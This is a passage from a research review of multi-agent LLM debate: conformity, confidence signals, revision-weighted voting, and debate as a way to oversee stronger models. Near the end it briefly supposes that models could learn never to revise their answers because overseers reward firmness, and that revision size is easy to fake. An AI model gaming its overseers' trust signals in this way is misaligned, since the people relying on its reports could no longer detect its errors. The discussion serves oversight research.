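Neither adding agents nor showing the peers' confidence helped. When only a minority of agents were right, the group outvoted them 71% to 100% of the time, though each run had only 5 to 21 such questions. Groups that mixed three models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, below the 71% to 77% of their best member. They also did slightly worse than their best member on ARC. Comparing a group with its best member is a demanding test, because a developer may not know in advance which member is best.

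Hu also added a hypothetical filter to the tipping-point model. On questions where wrong agents initially outnumbered right ones by at least four to one, groups without a filter always settled on a shared error. A filter with an AUROC of 0.64 reduced the rate only to 98%, and one with 0.89 reduced it to 41%. It took an AUROC of about 0.96 to nearly eliminate the errors. Current self-knowledge would therefore not stop groups from settling on shared errors, although the best of it could more than halve how often they do.

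Avoiding unanimous panels helped more than filtering did. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, models made about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as when the panel was mixed (2.35 times on ARC and 1.99 times on TruthfulQA). Developers cannot make peers disagree whenever they are wrong, but they can choose peers that are less likely to make the same mistakes. However, Qu, Fu and Hu found that mixed panels correct fewer wrong answers than panels that unanimously give the right answer.

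Another idea was to have a model state in advance what would justify changing its answer. In a small test with Qwen 2.5 7B, about 37% of 76 harmful revisions broke the model's own rule. Hu doesn't report the rate for beneficial revisions, so it is unclear whether harmful revisions break the rule more often.

### Peers who give reasons

In Hu's study, peers gave their choices without any argument, and the prompts told the models not to write out their reasoning, so the models had little opportunity to check anything before they switched. If a peer instead points out an arithmetic slip, a model can redo the calculation and learn something it did not know when it first answered. A filter that used the result could do better than one that relied only on the model's original confidence.

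Hu accepts this and recommends adding information before the revision by solving the problem again, using a tool or checking evidence. Spotting harmful revisions is still equivalent to spotting right first answers, but a successful check makes both easier. Lee found that Qwen3-4B corrected many more mistakes when it had room to write a full reply, which suggests that the effect could be large.

Persuasive arguments can also mislead. To measure this, *Who Flips?* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes an argument for a wrong option and the researchers show it to the same model or another one. The argument includes no sign of social disagreement, so any change of answer is a response to its content.

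### Do larger models know better when they are right?

Larger and newer models tend to have better self-knowledge, but size doesn't predict it reliably. For the Qwen 2.5 models Hu tested, the AUROC was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.78 at 7 billion, then stayed between 0.73 and 0.83 up to 72 billion on most tests. The largest model scored only 0.67 on TruthfulQA.

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649, while OpenAI's much smaller open-weight GPT-oss-20B scored 0.793. Averaged over all models, confidence was most informative on applied subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662).

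A model's AUROC can rise because the model gets better at detecting its mistakes or because it stops making some of its most confident errors. Cacioli separated the two by looking at questions that an older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.

| Older and newer model | AUROC | Confident errors the newer model fixed | Change in confidence on the errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
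| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and R1 | 0.734 to 0.769 | 47.4% | −1.8 |

Gemma 4 improved mostly by answering more questions correctly. Its average confidence on the questions it newly got wrong was 90.8, so a filter based on confidence would miss many of those mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 also became less confident in its remaining errors, which would make them easier to filter out, but Opus 4.7 showed no further drop in confidence on its errors.

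Other recent results are just as uneven. *BAS* (2026) reports that larger and more accurate models usually give more reliable confidence, with several exceptions. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.919, but GPT-4.1 nano reached 0.873 and GPT-5 nano only 0.644. The test had 108 questions, and GPT-5.5 answered all of them correctly, so there were no errors to test its confidence against.

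On a larger medical test, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compared models that give a probability for the option they select. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.784 to 0.901, with GPT-6 Luna Decisions at 0.895. When the models gave their answers a probability of at least 90%, Luna was wrong 2.7% of the time and another model, Solar Decide, was wrong 10.8% of the time.

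A model's "hallucination rate", or how often it gives a false answer instead of admitting ignorance, is a poor substitute for these measurements. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that accuracy rises with model size but the hallucination rate does not fall. In one edition of the benchmark's ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%, but it may decline most questions.

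The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that long reasoning can make models more accurate but worse at judging their own answers. It also says that newer models, such as GPT-5, can report on how they reach decisions about as well as people can, something GPT-4o could not do.

Developers can train models to judge their own accuracy better, but the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On questions like those in training, the predictions followed the models' accuracy. On other questions, they followed how consistently a model would give the same answer, which cannot reveal an error the model makes every time. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained confidence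 score reached an AUROC of 0.88 on one large set of questions but only about 0.6 on TruthfulQA, though the TruthfulQA test included only 164 answers.

### What revision size could add

Revision size is another signal of whether the first answer was right, so the same argument applies to it. Knowing that the model switched cannot help filter changed multiple-choice answers, because the model switched on all of them. How far its probabilities moved might help, since a narrow switch and a complete reversal could have different causes.

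A related experiment suggests that such measurements are useful but may largely repeat what confidence already shows. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a model with a copy of itself stored at lower numerical precision. The probability the copy gave to the original answer predicted errors better than whether the copy chose a different option. But adding the comparison to the model's own confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.009, to 0.691, while asking again with the answer options reordered raised it to 0.742. Neither test involved peers, so a model's response to other agents might contain information that these comparisons lack.

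Comparing revision sizes across agents is harder. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, whether they could answer questions from six tests. They then checked whether models that said yes to a question did better on it than models that said no. The rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between saying yes and answering correctly averaged 0.04 on general knowledge and 0.03 on olympiad mathematics. Among models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every test except one set of mathematics problems, where models trained to reason often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

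Models mostly agreed about which questions looked hard, but differed in how readily they said yes. The share of models that said yes often predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgement did, even when the researchers asked it 20 times. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 using the share and 0.62 using its own judgement.

If revisions work the same way, they will help an observer decide which questions' answers to distrust, but not which model to believe. Suppose model A usually closes 20% of the gap to its peers and model B usually closes 60%. On a hard question, A closes 30% and B closes 70%. Both moved 10 points more than usual, which suggests that the question is difficult but gives no reason to prefer A. But Moran and Whiting's yes-or-no judgements are less detailed than revision sizes, and the models made them before answering, so revisions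 could still reveal differences that the test missed.

A second model can help detect errors even if no model revises its answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable the answer was under the second model. On a broad test of knowledge, this detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. To justify another round of answers, revision size would have to add information that this simpler signal lacks.

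Both methods can miss errors that the models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku were both wrong on 15 of them and gave the same wrong answer on 10, about twice as many as expected by chance. All four models were wrong on six questions.

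## Do groups answer better when agents that move less count for more?

Giving more weight to people who resist influence has improved some human groups' estimates, but the evidence comes from only six questions. The gain is likely to be small for language models, and nobody appears to have compared this weighting with simpler votes that use the same number of replies.

### Picking out the people who resist

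*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) reanalyses a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, in which 144 participants estimated six facts about Switzerland. On most questions, participants saw their group's estimates or the group average before answering again.

The estimates spanned a wide range, so Madirolas and de Polavieja calculated each person's social weight from logarithms:

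social weight = (log second answer − log first answer) / (log group's answer − log first answer)

If someone says 100 km, the group says 400 km and the person moves to 200 km, the social weight is 0.5, because the person made one of the two doublings needed to reach the group's answer. The typical social weight was 0.53, but people fell into two clusters, one near 0 and one near 1.

To find the resisters' answer, they started with everyone and removed people one at a time, beginning with the highest social weight. At each step they took the geometric mean of the remaining people's first estimates (the average of the logarithms, converted back). They compared this mean with those of random subgroups of the same size to see whether the resisters really differed from the crowd. The final estimate averages the results from the cutoffs where they did. The procedure does not use the true answer.

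The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 km long. The whole crowd's answer was 302 km, and the resisters' was 714 km. Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that many people pictured a straight line, which would be about 288 km long. Someone who remembered that the border is winding would give a higher figure and have good reason to ignore the low ones.

They also looked for clusters of people with similar estimates and social weights. The ranges below cover four settings of this second method.

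| Question | Truth | Whole crowd | Resisters, by cutoff | Resisters, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 | 714 | 422–512 |
| Rapes registered in 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 | no usable cluster |
| Assaults registered in 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 6,170 | 3,881–7,699 |
| People per square kilometre | 184 | 115 | no distinct group | 171–177 |

At least one method improved the estimate on four of the six questions. On the other two, about murders and the growth of Zurich, neither method found a distinct group of resisters.

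Selecting the people who rated their own confidence highest, on a scale from 1 to 6, never produced an estimate that differed significantly from the crowd's. Most people reported low confidence, including most of those who then did not change their estimates, and the ratings accounted for only 3% of the variation in social weight. The resisters were also mostly different people from one question to the next, so selecting them did not simply pick out a few good estimators.

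### A small test with one kind of error

In all four successes, the crowd's answer was far too low. Doubling it would have cut the error on each question from between 38% and 60% to between 18% and 25%. Nobody could have known in advance to double it, whereas the resisters' estimates moved in the right direction without that knowledge. But all four questions had the same kind of error, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a crowd guesses too high or is already about right.

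The results also depend on choices that a user who doesn't know the answer could not check. The resisters' estimate of the border's length ranged from 464 to 816 km depending on the cutoff. One setting of the cluster method gave 3,881 assaults, hardly better than the crowd's estimate. Madirolas and de Polavieja searched for cutoffs and measured the improvement on the same answers, and searching many cutoffs makes a chance difference more likely. A fairer test would fix the procedure and then apply it to new questions. The revision coefficient of 0.25 in Becker's larger human networks suggests that the typical gain would be smaller than the border question implies.

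When agents' errors have a consistent direction, favouring the accurate agents is not always best. Tian, Sheng and colleagues worked out which weights bring a group's expected estimate closest to the truth in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026). All the weight should go to the least biased agents if everyone errs in the same direction, but if some err high and others low, the weights should make the errors cancel.

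Suppose three agents' answers are typically off by −20, +10 and +40. Using only the most accurate agent's answer leaves an error of 10. Giving two thirds of the weight to the first agent and one third to the last leaves no expected error, even though they are the two least accurate. To set such weights, a developer has to know each agent's bias, perhaps from earlier questions with known answers, because the size of an agent's revisions does not show whether its answers tend to be too high or too low.

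### Treating a change as a discovery

*FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats a change of answer in nearly the opposite way. It assumes that an agent that changes its answer has found a mistake, so the method takes credit away from the old answer and gives extra credit to the new one.

The scoring works as follows:

- Each agent's first answer earns 20 points.
- In round k of the debate, an agent that keeps its answer adds 20/(k + 1) points to it.
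- An agent that changes takes 25/(k + 1) points from its old answer and adds 30/(k + 1) to its new one.
- The answer with the most points wins, and the program picks at random if there is a tie.

Later rounds count for less because agents have by then read more of one another's replies and are more likely to be conforming.

Over the whole debate, the scoring favours agents that don't change their answers, even though a newly adopted answer gets one and a half times as many points in a round as a kept one. After one round, an agent that kept its answer has given it 20 + 10 = 30 points. An agent that changed has left 7.5 points on its old answer and put 15 on its new one. If there are only two options, it adds a net 7.5 points to the new answer, a quarter of what a steady agent contributes.

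Cui and colleagues tested the scoring in debates with an ordinary prompt and in debates with a cautionary one. The cautionary prompt warned agents that others might be spreading wrong answers and told them not to rely on the majority. The groups had three or four agents and combined a weak model with a much stronger one. The two-round figures cover six of the eight question sets.

| Debate | Score over all rounds | Majority vote on final answers |
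|---|---|---|
| Warned against conforming, one round | 64.4% | 55.7% |
| Ordinary prompt, one round | 61.4% | 54.1% |
| Warned against conforming, two rounds | 70.4% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary prompt, two rounds | 69.2% | 62.7% |

The scoring added between 6.5 and 8.7 points, much more than the warning did. Most question sets had only 80 questions, but the gain appears in all four comparisons.

It is less clear that the gain comes from interpreting changes correctly. Suppose three of four agents first answer A and one answers B, and then one agent moves from A to B. The final vote is tied, so a majority rule can only pick at random. The score gives A 67.5 points and B 45. But a plain count of every answer given in both rounds would also choose A, by five to three. Cui and colleagues compared their score only with a vote on the final answers, not with a plain count or a vote on the first answers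 alone, so their results can't show whether the bonus for new answers helps.

### When a new answer deserves extra credit

Both methods treat an answer that an agent abandons as suspect, but they differ in how they treat its replacement. If agents move because they know little, the new answer mostly repeats what the group has already said and deserves no extra weight, but if they move because they have found an error, it contains new information.

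For a yes-or-no question, the rates at which agents change their answers settle the matter. As before, a is an agent's initial accuracy, and h and b are the rates at which it changes right and wrong answers. The odds that a newly adopted answer is right are (1 − a)b to ah, and it is more reliable than a kept one when

b(1 − b) / (h(1 − h)) > (a / (1 − a))²

If agents change 5% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones, the left side is about 3.4, and the condition holds only if initial accuracy is below about 65%. At 90% initial accuracy, the left side would have to exceed 81. A bonus for new answers therefore makes most sense when agents often start out wrong and are much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

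Evidence from ordinary debates favours the explanation that agents move to follow the majority, not because their peers' reasons persuade them. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct, then judge again after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. Of the changes made by models that faced a clear majority, 96.3% went towards it. When Shu replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones and their reasons with stock justifications, 89.5% of changes still went towards the majority shown. Giving extra points for such changes would therefore count the majority's verdict twice.

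Cui and colleagues' warning might make agents change their answers more thoughtfully, or it might just make them less willing to change. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compares six ways of reducing conformity and finds that they share a single tradeoff, in which models that keep more right answers under pressure also accept fewer corrections. Cui and colleagues report that models without the relevant knowledge switched somewhat at random when told to resist the majority.

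Shu's experiment is also evidence against using raw firmness to compare models. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The seven models ranked almost the same by how often they changed with random verdicts as with real ones (rank correlation 0.99), so much of the difference between them is a stable habit. Weighting models by how little they move would give GLM-5-Turbo the most influence on nearly every question, whether or not it was more likely to be right.

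### Restoring answers that agents gave up

*DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) lets agents debate questions about images, then undoes the changes that look like giving in to peers. It measures an agent's uncertainty as the average negative log probability of the tokens the agent wrote, so a lower value means more certainty.

After three rounds of debate, the software compares each agent's final uncertainty with its lowest value in an earlier round. If the rise is more than half the standard deviation of the agent's uncertainty across the three rounds, the software restores the earlier answer. A judge model then reads one answer from each agent and decides the group's answer. The system also chooses the image resolution for each agent, so the full system's gains do not all come from restoring answers. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions as Nguyen and colleagues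 added each part.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 43.9% | 47.0% | 48.9% |
| With chosen resolutions | 44.7% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| With an adaptive certainty threshold as well | 45.1% | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| With earlier answers restored as well | 45.4% | 50.2% | 51.4% |

Restoring answers added 0.3, 1.3 and 0.9 points. With the Qwen model, the full system used about 30% more input tokens than ordinary debate. With an older model, LLaVA-Next 7B, it changed accuracy by +0.1, −0.7 and +1.5 points in three kinds of debate.

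Nguyen and colleagues also varied the multiplier that sets how large a rise in uncertainty has to be, using the Qwen model.

| Multiplier | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.2% | 43.3% | 50.2% | 47.2% | 45.3% |

Only the chosen setting, 0.50, beat the 48.9% the system reached without restoring answers, and three of the five settings did worse than ordinary debate. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a low multiplier makes the system react to ordinary fluctuations, while a high one makes it miss real losses of certainty.

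The rule's arithmetic makes such large differences hard to explain. If an agent's uncertainty goes from 0.20 to 0.21 to 0.22, the standard deviation is 0.008, so even this rise of 0.02 triggers a rollback at every multiplier in the table. With three rounds and a multiplier of 0.50, an agent whose uncertainty has risen from its minimum keeps its final answer only if the other early round was more than about 4.6 times as far above the minimum as the final round was. With a multiplier of 0.25, it must have been more than about 8.9 times as far. Halving the multiplier therefore affects only agents whose uncertainty differed sharply between the two early rounds and then ended near its lowest point. Such cases alone seem unlikely to lower accuracy by seven points, so random variation between runs, or some other difference, may explain part of the gap.

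A model can also become more certain just because it sees its own answer, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a Qwen model gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% before answering and 93.0% once its own answer was in the conversation.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that give in to a majority often still represent their original answer in their internal activity. But using these internally represented answers to choose the group's answer did not reliably improve accuracy.

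### The weights that the evidence implies

A developer can calculate how much each kind of revision should count instead of choosing points by hand. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) set out the standard result in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* and credit it to Nitzan and Paroush. If agents err independently and are right with known probabilities, the most accurate vote weights each agent by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability of being right. An agent that guesses at random between two options gets a weight of zero.

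Revisions change p. Taking logarithms of the earlier odds for kept and changed answers gives the new weight on an agent's first answer:

weight if it stays = ln(a / (1 − a)) + ln((1 − h) / (1 − b))

weight if it changes = ln(a / (1 − a)) + ln(h / b)

In the earlier invented example, a model changes 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. At those rates, staying adds ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17 and changing subtracts 1.39. Staying adds so little because the model also keeps 80% of its wrong answers.

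An agent that is right 90% of the time starts with a weight of 2.20, which rises to 2.37 if the agent keeps its answer and falls to 0.81 if it changes. Because 0.81 is still positive, an agent that changes should count for the answer it abandoned, at about a third of the strength of an agent that stayed. At 80% accuracy, a change reduces the weight to zero, and the agent should drop out of the vote. Below 80%, a change makes the weight negative, and the agent should count for its new answer.

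In a hypothetical group of five independent agents, each is right 90% of the time. Three first answer yes, and the other two answer no and don't revise their answers.

| Yes-voters who change | Weight for yes | Weight for no | Chance that yes is right | Majority of first answers | Majority of second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.11 | 4.74 | 91% | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 |
| 1 | 5.55 | 4.74 | 69% | yes, 3–2 | no, 3–2 |
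| 2 | 3.99 | 4.74 | 32% | yes, 3–2 | no, 4–1 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 4.74 | 9% | yes, 3–2 | no, 5–0 |

If one yes-voter changes to no, the weighted result is still yes, as in the first vote, even though the second vote has a majority for no. If two change, the weighted result is no, but with much less confidence than a 4–1 majority would suggest.

Such cases are rare when agents are accurate, so the weights barely improve the group's overall accuracy. The next table gives the expected accuracy of five independent agents that all change answers at these rates.

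| Accuracy of each agent at first | Majority of first answers | Majority of second answers | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

The weights are never worse than either plain vote, but they beat the better one by at most 0.4 points in these cases. Their main benefit is a sensible choice between first and second answers. A developer who knew the agents' accuracy and rates of change could get most of that benefit by using the break-even rule to decide which answers to count.

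Giving more weight to agents that move less would help more when their revisions are more informative. At the rates that Tang and Lin measured under expert disagreement, changing an answer subtracts 1.75 from its weight for Mistral 7B, and staying adds 0.95. For Claude Sonnet 4, a change subtracts only 0.11 and staying adds 0.04, so a developer could ignore its revisions with almost no loss. Weights from one model would be badly wrong for the other.

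The rates also depend on what an agent sees. In a 3–2 split, each yes-voter faces two opponents and each no-voter faces three. A no-voter that keeps its answer does so against more opposition, which may be better evidence that the answer is right or may only show that the model rarely changes its answers. The example used the same rates for every agent, but the developer of a real system would need to measure them separately for each split, each model and ideally each subject. This takes many questions with known answers, which the developer could also use to measure each model's accuracy and confidence directly.

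### Shared mistakes

Adding log-odds is valid only if the agents' errors are independent. Suppose each of five agents is wrong on 10% of questions, but half of those are questions that all five get wrong. When all five agree, adding their weights implies odds of 59,049 to 1 that they are right, but the true odds are about 14.5 to 1. A plain majority would be right 94.9% of the time, and no weighting could raise that above 95%, because all five agents are wrong on the other 5% of questions.

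In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether pooling answers helps when they can't be checked. They asked five open models from three families each question 25 times per model, which gave up to 125 votes per question. The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and events after the models' training.

They compared five rules: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by each answer's predicted popularity, and the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than the models predicted. The last rule is meant to find the correct answer when only a few models give it and they predict that the others will get it wrong. None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer. Compared with a majority vote, weighting by confidence raised GPT-oss-120B's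 accuracy on general facts from 80% to 84% but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on expert questions from 25% to 17%.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' explanation is that the models make the same mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The models also agreed more often than chance would predict when the researchers showed them random strings of characters and asked them to pick A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared knowledge cannot explain this, since the strings have no right answer, so the models seem to share habits of choosing.

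The experiment had 100 questions of each kind and only 35 expert ones, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few points. Accuracy on future events was close to 50% under every rule, which may mean that no model had useful information to pool. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for two rules that account for differences between models and relationships between their answers. It found that they consistently beat standard voting, including on a real healthcare problem.

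Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did not let the models revise their answers, so they did not test revision weights. But when agents share a mistake, like the models that all undercount the items in a jar, their peers' answers give them no reason to move. Weighting agents more heavily when they move less would then make the shared answer look more reliable.

When agents do disagree, the developer has to record their first answers before the debate removes the disagreement. In Shu's experiment, 291 programs had usable verdicts in every round. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 of them, and in 16 of those cases at least one model dissented. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the models were unanimous on all of them, so no weighting of the final verdicts could have corrected these mistakes.

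### The missing comparison

Two simple alternatives to revision weights are a majority vote on the first answers and a vote weighted by stated confidence. Neither needs a second round. Five agents that answer, read their peers' answers and answer again produce ten replies, so a fair comparison would also give the alternatives ten replies.

In theory, adding voters can raise accuracy more than using revision weights. If agents are independent and each is right 80% of the time, five agents with revision weights reach 94.6% accuracy at the rates above. Ten agents that answer once and take a majority vote, tossing a coin to break ties, reach 98.0%. But the extra five add nothing if they only repeat the first five's answers. Revision weights are therefore most useful when a developer has few models with independent errors and cannot get more.

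No published experiment appears to compare all three methods using equal compute. Motger and colleagues reviewed debate systems and found that 46.4% choose the answer by majority vote. They also describe votes weighted by an agent's confidence or its consistency across rounds, so some systems already give steadier agents more weight.

The closest test is *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which trains a classifier to decide when a minority's answer should replace the majority's. Of its 22 inputs, ten describe how the debate unfolded, four describe the votes and eight come from an audit of the agents' arguments. Across six sets of questions, the classifier corrected 39 wrong majorities and overturned 9 right ones, a net gain of 1.71 points. A language model acting as judge lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. The classifier's result suggests that records of a debate contain useful information, but the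 gain cannot be credited to revisions alone, since the classifier was trained on questions with known answers and the audit relied on GPT-4o.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) comes closer to isolating revisions. It reports how well a classifier predicts the outcome of debates between copies of a model. With only information from before the debate, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.669. Adding the number of agents that changed their answers in the first round, the level of agreement afterwards and whether the majority switched raised it to 0.768. Adding later rounds raised it to 0.846. However, the information from before the debate included whether the first answer was correct, which nobody would know in practice. A usable test would have to leave that out and check whether the first round's changes still improve predictions based on the agents' initial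 votes and confidence.

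## Could revision size help people oversee AI systems whose answers they cannot check?

Revision size could help people choose which AI answers to inspect. But it is too weak a signal, and probably too easy to fake, to justify accepting an answer just because a model kept it.

A supervisor can calculate revision size without an answer key or a record of the systems' past performance. Supervisors often lack such a record for hard work because nobody could mark the earlier answers. Even when a record exists, it gives only an average, while revision size is specific to the question at hand. At best, revision size would be one of several inputs, along with the systems' stated confidence, their initial disagreement and whatever parts of the work a person can check.

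Interpreting revision size is harder, because how often each system gives up right and wrong answers has to be measured on questions with known answers.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Most research on weak supervisors and strong systems has used the older kind of debate, in which models argue before a judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text the questions were about. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weaker benefits, or none, when judges could see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount these results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and suggest that some of the early gains came from debaters quoting the hidden text. They also cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of four oversight games, though every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew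 stronger.

In their own experiments, a strong model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with only the first model's defence in three of five pairings of models, and the critic made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Further rebuttals did not measurably improve the score, so one critique may give a supervisor most of the benefit of a longer exchange.

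People may be better judges than weak models are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Among model judges without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

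Neither side in these debates could change its position, so the debaters made no revisions to learn from. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each of up to five turns, each model read the other's argument, looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model then judged, and was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from both models.

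The judge contributed little, because it accepted the two models' agreed answer in at least 99.5% of cases. Always accepting the stronger model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, though a supervisor may not know which model is stronger.

The shares of each kind of move that Jiang and colleagues report give the rates at which each model changed its answer per turn.

| Model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers given up | Selectivity ratio |
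|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% | 1.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% | 1.8 |

Revisions help the supervisor most with Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6. When the two disagreed, Kimi was right about 65% of the time. If the two models move independently at these rates, Kimi's chance of being right rises to 75% when it keeps its answer and GLM gives way. It falls to 44% when GLM keeps its answer and Kimi gives way, so the supervisor should then switch to GLM's answer. Revisions help almost not at all with Claude and GPT-4o. Claude's chance of being right starts at 64%, rises only to 66% when GPT-4o alone gives way, and falls only to 62% when Claude alone does.

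### When the questions get harder

A supervisor has to measure these rates on questions that someone can grade, then rely on them for harder ones. Jiang and colleagues' results on three question sets are a reason for caution. GPQA covers graduate-level science, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam is the hardest of the three. The table uses GPT-4o mini as the judge.

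| Question set | Claude alone | Judge, after GPT-4o and Claude talked | Kimi alone | Judge, after GLM and Kimi talked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 60.3% | 67.5% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| SuperGPQA | 69.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% | 66.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 63.6% | 38.6% | 61.2% | 58.8% |

On GPQA, both pairs of models (GPT-4o with Claude, and Kimi with GLM) did better together than their stronger member did alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude mostly settled on the wrong answer, although one of them had always started with the right one. A supervisor who had learned from GPQA to trust the answer a pair settled on would have done worse than by picking one of the two first answers at random. This pair had only 88 questions from that exam, but the drop is too large to be chance. Kimi and GLM also lost their advantage over their stronger member.

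Experimental results show that the value of revisions can change from one set of questions to a harder one. Claims about their value on questions that nobody can answer have to rest on argument, because measuring it would require the answers.

A partial remedy is to measure the rates at several levels of difficulty and see whether they change. The hardest level could include work that someone can eventually mark, such as forecasts about events that later happen or proofs that a computer can check. Experts could also spend several days checking a small random sample of the real work. If a model's selectivity ratio falls steadily with difficulty, the supervisor should assume it is lower still on the questions beyond the sample.

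### When the systems share mistakes

Models trained on similar data make many of the same mistakes, as the experiments with crowds of models showed, and when they all make the same mistake, seeing each other's answers gives them no reason to change their own. Similar models can also mislead a supervisor when they disagree. Carro and colleagues put model judges on panels and used prompts to give some a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. The judges read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion.

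| Panel | Right minority judges who changed | Wrong minority judges who changed |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies of the same model, judges with the right answer gave way more often than those with the wrong one, so a supervisor who trusted the judges that held firm would have favoured wrong answers. In varied panels, judges with the wrong answer gave way more often, with a selectivity ratio of 2.5 in panels of seven. The difference between varied and uniform panels was statistically clear only at that size. The prompts also planted the judges' beliefs, so a judge that held firm was not necessarily drawing on its own knowledge.

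Some experimental evidence therefore supports choosing models from different developers, but this may not produce many revisions to read. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, agents that saw the same material kept their initial option in 92% to 97% of comparisons, and mixing model families made no difference. The paper recommends giving agents different information or tools instead, but does not test this. The idea makes sense in theory, since an agent that has read a different document has a reason to disagree and can tell the others something new.

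### Systems that learn to hold firm

If developers or users reward models whose answers they believe, and they believe answers that a model does not revise, a model can earn the reward by never revising its answers. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward.

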